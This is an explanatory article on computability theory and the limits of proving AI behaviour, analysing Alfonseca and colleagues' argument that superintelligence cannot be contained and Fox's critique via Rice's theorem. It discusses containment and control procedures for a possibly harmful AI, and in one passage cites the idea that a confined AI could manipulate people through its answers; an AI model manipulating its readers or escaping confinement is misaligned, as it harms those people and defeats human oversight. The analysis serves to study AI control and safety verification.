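# Logical limits on proving how an AI system will behave

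## What does it mean to prove how an AI system will behave?

Computability theory is the branch of mathematical logic that studies which questions an algorithm can answer. One of its founding results, from the 1930s, is that no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and determine whether it will ever print a given symbol. AI systems are programs, so the theory is relevant to what anyone can prove about them. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used it to argue that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI program will harm people. Matthew Fox disputed part of that conclusion in 2024.

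### Three demands

"Proving how a system will behave" can mean several things, and much confusion comes from mixing them up. In the most ambitious sense, it requires a single algorithm that, given any system, always finishes and correctly answers yes or no to a question about that system's behavior. Logicians call such an algorithm a decision procedure.

A more modest goal is to prove that one given system meets a specification, which is a precise statement of the behaviour the proof must guarantee. The proof is a finite argument that can be checked line by line. It can use any peculiarity of that system and need not work for any other.

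Evidence that a system probably behaves as intended, such as test results, records of past runs or statistics, is weaker still. Software already relies on such evidence. Lecture slides from Brown University describe tools that detect when a variable has held the same type of value on every run so far, then produce specialised code on the assumption that it always will. The tools also add guards to the code, because the type may differ on the next run.

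Gathering evidence about how a program will behave, proving how it will behave, and finding a test that works for every program are three different tasks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) describes a machine that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem (no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2) and halts if it finds one. If the machine ran for a year without halting, that would be rather weak evidence that it never halts, since the smallest counterexample might be enormous. Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem, which came after more than three centuries, established that the machine runs for ever. This proved how one system behaves, but it did not provide a general test for halting, and no such test can exist.

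### Programs, machines and the Church-Turing thesis

To prove that no algorithm can do something, one needs a definition of "algorithm" that covers all of them. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, supplied one by analysing what a person does when calculating on squared paper. The person distinguishes finitely many symbols, passes through finitely many states of mind and changes one symbol at a time. A Turing machine likewise has a finite set of symbols and states, a tape divided into squares, and a head that scans one square at a time. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a table fixes what to write, whether to move a square left or right, and which state comes next. This table is the machine's program. The tape never runs out, unlike the memory of a physical computer.

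Because a machine's table is a finite string of symbols, another machine can receive it as input. Turing used this to construct a universal machine, a program that can run any other program. If $M_i$ is the machine with table number $i$, the universal machine $U$ satisfies $U(i, w) = M_i(w)$ for every input $w$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) describes the universal machine as a bare-bones logical model of almost every modern digital computer. A Turing machine could therefore run any AI system that runs on such a computer, and another program could take the system's code and stored numbers as input and examine them.

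The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. An effective method consists of finitely many exact instructions and reaches its result in finitely many steps, and a person could follow it with paper and pencil, without insight or ingenuity. The thesis equates this informal idea with a formal one, so it is not a theorem, and Turing conceded that the arguments for it must be "fundamentally, appeals to intuition". The main support for it is that quite different definitions of computability agree. Alonzo Church had proposed one based on repeated substitution in formulas, and Turing proved that it picks out the same computable functions as his own. Almost all mathematicians now accept the thesis. If it is true, a proof that no Turing machine can perform some task is also a proof that no algorithm can, in any programming language and on any hardware.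 That includes an AI built to inspect other AIs, as long as it too is a program.

### The halting problem

A question about programs has infinitely many instances, one for each program. The question is decidable if a decision procedure for it exists and undecidable if none does. A question meets the weaker standard of being semi-decidable if some algorithm confirms every "yes" case in finite time, though it may run forever on a "no" case. Whether a program halts on a given input is semi-decidable, because one can run the program and wait for it to halt. If a question and its opposite are both semi-decidable, the question is decidable, because one can run both algorithms side by side and one of them must finish.

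"Undecidable" always describes a whole family of instances. It cannot describe a single program, because one of two trivial algorithms, "print yes" and "print no", is certainly right about that program. The difficulty is to find out which, and that takes a proof. (Whether a proof exists for every program that behaves well is a further matter, on which Gödel's incompleteness theorems bear.)

The halting problem is the question of whether a given program halts on a given input. The usual proof that it is undecidable is as follows.

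1. Suppose that a decision procedure *H* exists. Given any program *p* and input *x*, it returns "yes" if *p* halts on *x* and "no" if *p* runs for ever.
2. Use *H* to write a new program *q*. The input to *q* is the code of some program *p*, and *q* begins by calling *H* to find out whether *p* halts when *p* receives its own code as input.
3. If *H* returns "yes", *q* goes into an endless loop. If *H* returns "no", *q* halts at once.
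4. Now run *q* on its own code. By construction, *q* halts on *q* exactly when *H* returns "no" for that case, which is exactly when *q* does not halt on *q*.
5. That is a contradiction. Every part of *q* other than *H* is plainly possible to write, so *H* cannot exist.

The argument applies to any algorithm *H*, whether a list of rules or a superhuman theorem prover, because *q* can call *H* and do the opposite of what it predicts. Every candidate for *H* therefore gives a wrong answer or never finishes on at least one program. The argument does not show how common such programs are, or whether anybody would want to build one.

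Turing's 1936 paper, which textbooks usually credit with this result, proved a slightly different one. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) explains that Turing showed no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine ever prints a given symbol. He designed his machines to run for ever, printing the digits of a number, and the word "halt" does not occur in the paper. Stephen Kleene gave the familiar halting argument in a 1952 book, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. The two problems are easy to convert into each other. For example, if a program is altered to print a special symbol just before it halts, finding out whether it prints that symbol also settles whether it halts. Turing's version is arguably more natural for AI, because few people mind whether a chatbot's program eventually stops, but many would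 like to know whether it will ever produce a certain output.

Hamkins and Nenu also identify which programs make it hard to decide whether a program halts. If a program halts, running it will eventually show that. A program stuck in a repeating loop is also easy to detect, because its state, tape and head position eventually all recur exactly, and from then on it can only repeat itself. The hard cases are programs that run forever without repeating, like the Fermat machine, which keeps moving on to new numbers.

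### Rice's theorem

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. This result, known as Rice's theorem, extends undecidability far beyond halting. A property is semantic if it depends only on the function a program computes, so if two programs return the same outputs for the same inputs and run forever on the same inputs, either both have the property or neither does. A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it.

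The proof is a reduction, which shows that one problem is at least as hard as another by turning any instance of the second into an instance of the first. This one turns questions about whether a program halts into questions about whether a program has a given property. Suppose that a procedure *D* decides a non-trivial semantic property, and let *N* be a program that runs forever on every input. Assume that *N* lacks the property. (If *N* has it, work with the opposite property, which *D* also decides once its answers are swapped.) Since the property is non-trivial, some program *G* has it.

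For any program *a* and input *i*, we can write a program *T* that first runs *a* on *i* and discards the result. *T* then runs *G* on its own input *x* and returns whatever *G* returns. If *a* halts on *i*, *T* computes the same function as *G*, so it has the property. If *a* never halts on *i*, *T* never gets to running *G*, so it computes the same function as *N* and lacks the property. Applying *D* to the code of *T*, without running *T*, would therefore decide whether *a* halts on *i*. No algorithm can decide that for all *a* and *i*, so *D* cannot exist.

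No general test can determine whether a program will ever output the word *fire*. Suppose *T* runs program *a* on input *i* and then outputs *fire*. *T* outputs the word if and only if *a* halts, so a general test for the word would also be a general test for halting. The same problem arises with more mundane properties, such as whether a variable *x* ends every run of a program with the same value. The lecture notes in Georgia Tech's *Static Program Analysis* use a program that sets *x* to 0, runs some machine for a randomly chosen number of steps, and sets *x* to 1 if the machine finished in that time. The variable always ends at 0 exactly when the machine never halts. Every run of this program stops, so the property is undecidable even for programs that always halt. Rice proved a related general result by extending the theorem to functions defined on every input.

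Rice's theorem does not apply to properties that depend on a program's code rather than only on the function it computes. For example, we can decide whether a Turing machine has 100 states by counting the states in its table. This property is not semantic, because adding a state that the machine never enters changes the count but not the function. *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification* (Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, 2018) gives program size as a similar case, and points out that we can also decide whether a program halts on input 0 within *n* steps by running it for *n* steps. Not all properties outside the theorem's scope are decidable, so each needs its own argument.

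The theorem rules out a general test that works for every program, including contrived ones like *T*. It leaves room for proofs about particular systems, and Rice himself added that "there will exist special methods for particular functions".

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a procedure that examines a system and either approves it as having a stated property or does not. It is sound if it never approves a system that lacks the property, and complete if it approves every system that has it. In the formal definition that Cousot and colleagues use, a verifier must always finish and output either "true" or "don't know", so a system that is not approved may still have the property.

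Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A verifier that rejects every program is sound because it never approves one wrongly, and a verifier that approves every program is complete because it never rejects one wrongly, but neither is useful. A verifier that always finishes and is both sound and complete would approve exactly the programs that have the property, so it would be a decision procedure for that property. Rice's theorem shows that no such procedure exists for any non-trivial semantic property.

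Practical tools accept some errors by design. The Brown slides recommend algorithms "that are wrong in a predictable way". A common method, described in the Georgia Tech notes, is to compute a set that includes every state the program can reach, and possibly others, and then check it for bad states. If it contains none, the program is safe. If it contains one, the program may be unsafe, or it may never reach that state. The notes illustrate the second case with a program that computes *x* + (−*x*), which is always 0, and an analyser that tracks only signs. When *x* is positive, the analyser is adding a positive number to a negative one, and the result could have any sign. If the specification requires the output to be 0, the analyser will reject the program even though it is correct.

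Testing, by contrast, can approve systems that misbehave. Suppose a laboratory approves every system that passes a fixed set of tests, and a system fails a test only by misbehaving. The laboratory will never reject a well-behaved system, so its procedure is complete. But the procedure is unsound if a system can misbehave in a way the tests do not cover.

Cousot and colleagues proved that every sound verifier for a non-trivial semantic property can be improved. Any such verifier fails to approve some program *Q* that has the property. Adding one line that approves *Q* by name keeps the verifier sound and makes it strictly stronger. So for each safe program, there is some sound verifier that approves it. But whoever adds the line needs to know that *Q* is safe, which again requires proving something about *Q*.

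### Confirming harm and confirming its absence

Suppose a specification defines some harmful act precisely enough for an observer to recognise it in a program's output. An examiner with the code can then run the program in isolation on all possible inputs, taking one step on the first input, then two steps on each of the first two, then three on each of the first three, and so on. If any input leads to the harmful act, this search finds it in a finite time, so the claim "This program will do harm on some input" is semi-decidable.

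Watching a program run cannot, in general, confirm that it never does harm. It could do harm after a million harmless steps, and even if it has behaved well on every input so far, there may be infinitely many left to try. For some programs, reading the code gives a proof of good behaviour in a few lines. But no algorithm, whether it runs programs, reads them or searches for proofs about them, can confirm every safe program as safe without also approving some unsafe ones. If one could, we could run it alongside a search for harm. One of the two would finish for every program, and together they would form a decision procedure that Rice's theorem rules out.

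This also means that a sound verifier for the absence of harm will fail to approve some safe systems, even if it is allowed to run forever on some inputs. For the property of halting on a given input, that allowance is enough to make a verifier both sound and complete, because it can run the program and approve it when it stops.

Some requirements have no one-sided test, either for confirming that a system meets them or for showing that it fails them. The central problem in Turing's paper was whether a machine prints infinitely many digits, which Hamkins and Nenu class as strictly harder than the halting problem. A comparable requirement for an AI service would be that it never stops responding to requests. No finite run can confirm that it will keep responding forever, or refute this, since a system that has gone silent might resume.

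## What did Alfonseca and colleagues prove?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) posted a preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, in which they used the halting problem to argue that no perfect safety check for a superintelligent AI can exist. They took the term "superintelligence" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who uses it for an AI smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) published a revised version under the same title in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*.

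The 2021 version starts from a best case in which engineers have confined a superintelligence so well that it cannot hurt anyone, and experts are testing it to decide whether to let it out. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had argued in 2012 that such an AI should stay confined whatever the circumstances. Alfonseca and colleagues used computability theory to ask whether the experts could ever verify that it is harmless. Their proof is the same in both versions, but they worded the revision a little more cautiously. In the 2016 abstract they call containment impossible, while in the 2021 abstract they say this only of "total containment".

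### Earlier arguments of the same form

The idea of using a halting-problem argument against a safety check is much older. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by inserting a possibly altered copy of itself. Suppose a procedure *D* can tell whether any given program is a virus. Cohen sketched a program that calls *D* on itself and infects other programs only if *D* answers "not a virus". *D*'s answer is wrong either way, just as *H* is wrong about the program *q* in the usual proof that halting is undecidable.

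Cohen did not conclude that detection was pointless, and Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, likewise writes of the theorem that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless". Cohen's sample virus marks each file it infects with 1234567 in the first line, so a check of first lines catches it, but an attacker who knows about the check can change the number. Since exact detection is impossible, Cohen suggested tolerating some false alarms and some missed viruses. The only policy he considered provably safe at the time was isolation, with users sharing nothing, and he thought this unacceptable to anyone who wanted to benefit from other people's work.

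In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014), Englert, Siebert and Ziegler applied the halting problem to moral decisions. In their thought experiment, an engineer with a criminal past has written the software for a railway switch. She hands over the complete source code, and a robot must decide whether to release her. It must keep her in custody if the software could ever send a trolley onto a track where people are working, and free her otherwise. The code always determines the right answer, but no algorithm can find it in every case.

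Englert and colleagues then let the engineer promise that her software always finishes in a time proportional to the length of its input, but the halting problem still applies. Given any program *B* and input *y*, she could write software that reads an input of length *n*, simulates *n* steps of *B* on *y*, and throws the switch if *B* halts within those steps. Each run is short, but the software will throw the switch on some input if and only if *B* eventually halts on *y*. A robot that could always judge the software could therefore also solve the halting problem.

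The same paper recommends that makers of intelligent machines supply a specification, the software, and a proof that a computer can check. This is consistent with the theorem because each maker has to prove something only about its own product. Englert and colleagues also worried that a government might excuse a war crime by an autonomous weapon as a mathematically unavoidable error. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) makes a related argument, using the halting problem to deny that anyone can be certain a machine will always reach a moral decision.

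### The proof

Alfonseca and colleagues model a superintelligent machine as a program *R* that receives an input *D*, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to its output. They then define two functions:

- *Harm(R, D)* returns TRUE if running *R* on *D* harms humans, and FALSE if it does not.
- *Control(R, D)* disables the run if *Harm(R, D)* is TRUE, and allows it if *Harm(R, D)* is FALSE.

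The proof uses a two-line program, *HaltHarm(T, I)*. The first line runs a Turing machine *T* on an input *I*. The second line calls *HarmHumans()*, a routine that harms people and finishes in a finite time.

1. Running *T* harms nobody, because a Turing machine only reads and writes its own tape. So *HaltHarm* does harm if and only if it gets to its second line, which happens if and only if *T* halts on *I*.
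2. Suppose that *Harm* is computable, and apply it to the program *HaltHarm* with the input (*T*, *I*). It returns TRUE if and only if *T* halts on *I*.
3. *Harm* would therefore decide the halting problem for every *T* and *I*. No algorithm can do that, so no algorithm computes *Harm*.

Alfonseca and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that the harming problem is undecidable. Their proof requires only one routine that certainly does harm and one kind of computation that certainly does not, so it doesn't depend on a theory of what harm is.

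*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine that can serve as an example of *T*. It has only 25 states and searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, the 1742 claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The machine starts on a blank tape and checks the even numbers in order (4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3, 8 = 3 + 5, and so on). It halts if it ever reaches one that is not the sum of two primes.

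If we give this machine to *HaltHarm*, the program stays on its first line for as long as the search continues. If the conjecture is true, the search never ends and nobody is harmed. If it is false, the machine eventually halts and *HaltHarm* moves on to its second line. A single call to *Harm* would therefore settle the conjecture, which Blanchard and colleagues count among the oldest open problems in mathematics. That would be remarkable but not contradictory, because somebody may settle the conjecture without *Harm*. The contradiction arises only because *Harm* must also determine whether every other *T* halts.

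Wiles proved that the Fermat machine never halts, so *HaltHarm* is harmless when given that machine as *T*. Alfonseca and colleagues write that any solution to the harming problem must simulate the program in isolation, and their abstract describes such simulation as impossible. This is too strong, because Wiles did not simulate anything and a universal machine can simulate any program. But simulation never gives the answer "harmless" when *T* runs forever. Theorem 1 does not depend on the claim about simulation, since its proof covers every way of computing *Harm*.

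### One program with undecidable inputs

Theorem 1 is about arbitrary programs and inputs, but its proof uses *HaltHarm* as *R* throughout and varies only the input *D*. The proof therefore shows more than the theorem states. Even for this one two-line program, whose code anyone can read, no algorithm can separate all the harmful inputs from the harmless ones.

Undecidability requires an infinite family of instances, and here the instances are the inputs to a single program, *HaltHarm*. No algorithm can decide, for every input, whether it is safe to run *HaltHarm* on that input, which is the question its operator would face. A question about the program as a whole may still be easy. For example, *HaltHarm* does harm on at least one input, because some Turing machines halt, so an inspector who had to approve or reject it before its release would reject it at once.

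We need many programs to make the inspector's question undecidable too. For each pair (*T*, *I*), we can write a separate program that has the pair built into its code, ignores its own input, and does harm if and only if *T* halts on *I*. An inspector who could judge all of these programs correctly could solve the halting problem. Theorem 1 as stated also covers this case, since it allows any *R*.

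### Does a useful AI have to work like HaltHarm?

Theorem 1 does not mention superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues make the connection with Assumption 2, which requires that *R* be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, that *D* include every input such a machine can run, and that the language of *R* contain at least one operation like *HarmHumans()*. They conclude in Corollary 3 that "The containment problem is incomputable".

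The ability to run any program is not enough to make harm undecidable. For example, a program could run any *T* on any *I* and then display the word "finished". No algorithm can determine for every input whether the word will appear. But if the word is harmless, so is every run, and *Harm* can always return FALSE for this program. *HaltHarm* is different because it does something harmful when the computation ends.

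The requirement about *HarmHumans()* does not close this gap, because it applies to the language and not to the program. Most programs never use most of the operations their language offers. The requirement does guarantee that someone could write *HaltHarm* in the language, so Corollary 3 holds for the class of all programs in that language. Alfonseca and colleagues explain the corollary as meaning that no single algorithm solves an arbitrary instance of the containment problem.

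To cover one particular superintelligence, the argument also needs an algorithm that turns any *T* and *I* into an input on which that system does harm if and only if *T* halts on *I*. Such an algorithm would exist for an agent that runs any code people send it and obeys every instruction, because someone could tell it to run *T* on *I* and, once the program finished, do some specified harm. This method would fail if the agent reliably refused to do the harm, though a less obvious method might work. It would also fail if the agent abandoned any code still running after a million steps, because an examiner could run the code for that many steps and see whether it finishes.

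Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate the suggestion that engineers should build more restricted systems. They reply that a superintelligence would be written in a Turing-complete language (one that can express any computation) and would have powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. They consider this unavoidable if machines are to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. However, a program written in a Turing-complete language can still be easy to predict, such as one that prints today's date. A system could also perform unrestricted computations about an epidemic but be able to act only by displaying a report.

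That last restriction would help only if a report can't do harm. The paper cites an experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, as evidence that an AI limited to answering questions could still manipulate the people who read its answers. Yampolskiy proposed allowing only yes-or-no answers for this reason. If words are dangerous enough, almost any output could serve as *HarmHumans()*, and a useful system would resemble *HaltHarm* more than it appears to.

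### Over-cautious control

*Control* has to allow a run if and only if the run is harmless. If *Control* always reached a decision, we could compute *Harm* by checking whether it allowed or disabled the run. *Harm* is undecidable, so *Control* is impossible, though the paper does not spell out this reasoning.

A control that allows only harmless runs is possible if it may also block some harmless runs. For *HaltHarm*, such a control could simulate *T* for a million steps and allow the run only if *T* has entered a repeating loop by then. This control always finishes, never allows a harmful run, and allows infinitely many harmless ones. But it would block the Goldbach machine even if the conjecture is true. In the language of verifiers, the control is sound but not complete.

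The paper's list of terms defines a machine as containable if some strategy stops it from acting "when there is a reason to predict" harm and allows it to act otherwise. Depending on what counts as a reason, even an over-cautious control may meet this definition. Corollary 3 concerns the stricter version, in which the control must be right about every run.

The theorem does not establish how much useful behaviour a sound control would have to block. Alfonseca and colleagues observe that the most secure method of confinement could make an AI useless. *HaltHarm* is a poor guide to how much would be lost, because its harmless runs are the ones that never finish, so blocking them loses nothing. The proof also does not cover a control that lets the program start and interrupts it at the call to *HarmHumans()*, since *Control* must decide in advance.

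### Recognising a superintelligence

Alfonseca and colleagues then claim that we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived, because whether a machine is intelligent is undecidable too. They rely on Rice's theorem, which they state as saying that any non-trivial property of a Turing machine is undecidable. Their examples are "harm humans" and "display superintelligence".

As stated, this is false, because Rice's theorem covers only semantic properties. The claim therefore needs the premise that superintelligence is a semantic property, which the paper does not argue for. Superintelligence may also depend on speed, which is not a semantic property, since a machine that took a billion years over each answer would hardly seem intelligent. Fox later questioned whether Rice's theorem applies here at all. Theorem 1 is not affected, because its proof uses the halting problem directly,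 without Rice's theorem.

Even if the premise is true, it follows only that no test can correctly classify every program as superintelligent or not. People could still recognise a particular superintelligent program from what it did. Superintelligence would arrive as a particular machine, so the worry that we might miss its arrival needs a different argument.

### The authors' qualifications

In the 2021 version, Alfonseca and colleagues added a qualification that is not in the preprint. They note that researchers have made progress on other incomputable problems, such as verifying source code, by accepting approximate solutions. For containment, they conclude that the best we can hope for is "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in judging whether a machine is harmful.

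This conclusion is more useful than impossibility, but it does not quite follow from the theorem. A verifier that may answer "don't know" can avoid ever approving a harmful program, and a proof about one program involves no error rate. Even a procedure that must always answer yes or no may err on infinitely many programs without having a positive error rate. Those programs can still be a vanishing share of the total, as square numbers are among whole numbers. Englert and colleagues also point out that what counts as getting "most" instances of the halting problem right depends heavily on how one encodes the programs.

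The other qualification, which appears in both versions, is that billions of programs run every day without any formal guarantee of safety. Alfonseca and colleagues remark that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone will not start a chain of events that ends in nuclear war. People use their phones anyway, confident "for all practical purposes" that they are not dealing with one of the troublesome cases. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, partly because it is harder to make assumptions about systems that learn, but they accept that computability theory cannot settle the question.

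### Busy beavers

The paper conveys how hard containment would be in practice by comparing it with a game that the mathematician Tibor Radó invented in 1962. The game covers all Turing machines with *n* states and two symbols that eventually halt when started on a blank tape. The busy beaver is the one that leaves the most non-blank symbols on its tape. That number of symbols is written Σ(*n*), and *S*(*n*) is the largest number of steps that any of these machines takes.

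No algorithm can compute *S*(*n*) for every *n*. If one could, we could decide whether any machine halts from a blank tape by running it for *S*(*n*) steps, because a machine still running after that would never stop.

When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote their paper, mathematicians knew the busy beavers only for machines with up to four states. The best five-state machine known, which Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found in 1989, halts after 47,176,870 steps and leaves 4,098 symbols. About 40 other five-state machines seemed to run for ever, but nobody had proved that they did, so one of them might have beaten this record. Alfonseca and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that inspecting a superintelligence, which could have any number of states, would be harder than solving the five-state case.

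Blanchard and colleagues settled the five-state case by proving that *S*(5) = 47,176,870 and Σ(5) = 4,098, which confirmed that Marxen and Buntrock had found the winner. Allen Brady, who had solved the four-state case, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove this. The proof came from an online collaboration that Tristan Stérin started in 2022. Most of the participants had no academic post. In 2024 a contributor known as mxdys released a version in Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof.

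There are about 16.7 trillion five-state machines, but listing them carefully left only 181,385,789 to examine. The collaborators ran these through a series of "deciders", each of which determines whether the machines in some large family halt. Nearly all the deciders use the same idea as the program analysers in the Georgia Tech notes. They construct a set of configurations that includes every one the machine can reach, then check that no step leads out of the set and that it contains no halting configuration.

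No decider could settle thirteen of the machines, so each needed its own proof. One of them runs for more than 5.41 × 10<sup>51</sup> steps before it settles into an infinite loop, and the Coq proof for another takes almost 7,000 lines. According to the July 2026 issue of *TMBR*, BusyBeaverWiki's monthly research bulletin, Marcelo Fornet used the AI model Claude to translate most of the full Coq proof into Lean, another proof-checking language, and the translation was complete by the end of the month.

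This makes a small part of the original problem decidable. If *HaltHarm* accepts only five-state, two-symbol machines that start on a blank tape, we can always compute *Harm* correctly by running *T* by itself for 47,176,870 steps, then returning TRUE if it has halted and FALSE if it has not. The 2021 version of the paper includes a remark, absent from the preprint, that covers results of this kind: the busy beaver problem may be decidable for a given *n*, but the complexity of the algorithm has to grow without limit as *n* increases.

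The six-state case is much harder. The paper gave the record as a machine that Pavel Kropitz found in 2010, which runs for more than 10<sup>36,534</sup> steps. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that mxdys broke the record twice in June 2025, nine days apart. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives the new lower bound as about 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.1. Here 10↑↑*k* means a tower of *k* tens, each the exponent of the one below, so 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power of ten billion.

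By 30 October 2026, 608 six-state machines remained undecided, counting equivalent machines as one. There had been 999 at the end of August, according to the August issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026). The September issue (2026) attributes much of September's progress to AI solvers. One of the remaining machines, Antihydra, poses a problem similar to the Collatz conjecture, which concerns the result of repeatedly applying a simple arithmetic rule to a whole number. Nobody can determine *S*(6) without solving Antihydra's problem.

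The usual methods of mathematics cannot establish the value of *S* for machines with enough states. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 748-state machine that halts if and only if the standard axioms of set theory contradict one another. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that those axioms, if they are consistent, cannot prove that this machine runs for ever, and so cannot establish *S*(748). According to BusyBeaverWiki, a Twitter user working with the AI model GPT-6 Astra claimed in September 2026 to have found a 256-state machine whose behaviour is independent of set theory in the same way, but a formal version of the argument was still in progress.

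The number of states is a poor measure of difficulty, so these results do not show that a superintelligence would be harder to inspect. A machine with a million states and no instruction to halt will never halt, but nobody knows whether the 25-state Goldbach machine will. Alfonseca and colleagues call the inspection of a superintelligence "harder from a computability point of view", but this is technically wrong for harm as their proof defines it. An imaginary oracle that could answer every halting question would reveal both whether a program ever calls *HarmHumans()* and which machines are the busy beavers. In practice, the collaborators who found *S*(5) had to deal with every five-state machine, including bizarre ones that nobody would have designed, while a developer can choose to build a system that is easier to analyse.

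## Does Rice's theorem apply to intelligence, containment and morality?

Alfonseca and colleagues inferred from Rice's theorem that no algorithm can decide whether a machine is intelligent. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that intelligence, containment and morality probably depend on more than the function a program computes, such as how fast the program runs. If so, they are not semantic properties, and the theorem does not apply to them.

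Fox separates two problems. The "easy problem of desires" is to say what people want from intelligent machines. It is not really easy, but there may be a short list of desires that nearly everyone shares, such as that humans keep some control. The "hard problem of desires" is to make sure that the machines fulfil them. Being certain of this would require a mathematical proof, based on a description of the machine and a precise statement of each desire. Fox assumes that these statements have been written, and asks under what conditions a decision procedure could determine whether an arbitrary machine satisfies them.

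### Why treat an intelligent machine as a Turing machine?

Fox adapts a definition from the statistician I. J. Good. An intelligent machine is a physical system that is on a par with humans in many, if not all, intellectual activities. It runs a program, and it acts on the world only according to that program's output. Fox's premise is that every such program is a Turing machine, or in symbols

$$\mathrm{IM} \subseteq \mathrm{DTM},$$

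where DTM is the set of all deterministic Turing machines and IM is the set of programs that intelligent machines run.

To justify this, Fox relies on the physical Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a physical system can compute a function if and only if a Turing machine can. The ordinary Church-Turing thesis is not quite enough, because it concerns what a person could work out by following instructions, and a machine might exploit a physical process that nobody could imitate with pencil and paper.

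One half of the thesis, that physical systems can compute anything a Turing machine can, is straightforward, because a clerk with pencil and paper can carry out any Turing machine's instructions. Fox argues for the other half, that a Turing machine can compute anything a physical system can, in three steps. As far as anyone knows, quantum mechanics governs everything in the universe. A quantum computer can simulate any quantum system. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though it may need exponentially more time. If the thesis is true, a Turing machine could compute the result of encoding a string in entangled particles, throwing them into a black hole and decoding the radiation that later came out.

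The evidence for the physical Church–Turing thesis is weaker than for the ordinary, mathematical one. Piccinini (2011), in *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, notes that the original arguments support only the mathematical thesis, although he defends a modest version of the physical one. Each theory of physics also has its own physical thesis, as *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (2026) points out, and some may be true while others are false. General relativity is the usual source of possible exceptions. *A quantum-information-theoretic complement to a general-relativistic implementation of a beyond-Turing computer* (2014) discusses a proposal by Németi and Dávid that future generations might use relativistic experiments to solve the halting problem.

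None of this matters much for existing AI systems, which run on ordinary computers. The physical thesis would matter if someone built an AI, or a device for examining AIs, that relied on such exotic physics.

### Properties of functions and traits of machines

A Turing machine $M$ computes a function $\varphi_M$. If $M$ halts on the input $x$, then $\varphi_M(x)$ is the string it leaves on its tape. Otherwise, $\varphi_M(x)$ is undefined. Fox uses the word "property" for a set of computable functions and "trait" for a set of Turing machines. For example, "returns 0 for every input" is a property, while "has 100 states", "is universal" and "is intelligent" are traits.

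The distinction matters because many machines compute the same function. One program for the Fibonacci numbers might store each number and add the last two, while another recalculates the whole sequence every time. In fact every computable function has infinitely many machines, since anyone can take a machine that computes it and add steps that achieve nothing. Logicians call this the padding lemma. Fox groups all the machines that compute the same function as $M$ into the machine class of $M$:

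$$[M] = \{N \in \mathrm{DTM} : \varphi_N = \varphi_M\}.$$

A trait $T$ is semantic if, whenever a machine $M$ has it, so does every other machine that computes the same function ($[M] \subseteq T$ for every $M$ in $T$). Fox calls every other trait syntactic. To show that a trait is syntactic, it is enough to find two machines that compute the same function, only one of which has the trait.

The word "syntactic" is a little misleading because it suggests something about how the code is written, but Fox also applies it to properties involving running time or memory use, which someone might discover only by running the machine.

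Fox describes this formalism as similar to formal language theory but mathematically distinct from it. In formal language theory, a language is a set of strings, and a Turing machine recognises a language if it accepts exactly the strings in it. Textbooks often state Rice's theorem in terms of properties of languages. Two machines that recognise the same language cannot differ in such a property.

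Fox uses part of the same setup, giving every Turing machine a number. A trait $T$ then corresponds to the set $L_T$ of numbers whose machines have the trait, and $T$ is decidable if an algorithm can tell, for every number, whether it belongs to $L_T$. But a trait classifies the machines themselves, so two machines can recognise the same language, or compute the same function, even though only one has the trait.

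### Rice's theorem for traits

Fox's Theorem 3 states that every non-trivial semantic trait is undecidable. The proof translates the claim about machines into a claim about functions and then applies the original theorem:

1. Let $T$ be a non-trivial semantic trait, and let $P$ be the set of all functions that machines in $T$ compute.
2. A machine is in $T$ if and only if its function is in $P$. If $N$ is in $T$, then $\varphi_N$ is in $P$ by definition. Conversely, if $\varphi_N$ is in $P$, some machine $M$ in $T$ computes the same function. So $N$ belongs to $[M]$, and since $T$ is semantic, $N$ is in $T$ too.
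3. $P$ is a non-trivial property. It is not empty, because $T$ is not. It does not contain every computable function, because some machine lacks $T$, and by step 2 its function is not in $P$.
4. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every machine whether its function is in $P$. Step 2 shows that this is the same question as whether the machine is in $T$, so $T$ is undecidable.

Step 2 of the argument requires $T$ to be semantic. If $T$ were the trait of having exactly 100 states, for example, the doubling function would be in $P$ because some machine with 100 states computes it, but many other machines that compute it have more than 100 states and so lack the trait.

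Theorem 3 restates Rice's theorem. Its main use is to make it hard to overlook the assumption that the trait is semantic, which Alfonseca and colleagues had left out. The theorem does not cover syntactic traits, which may be decidable or, as Fox's Proposition 4 states, undecidable.

### Combining traits

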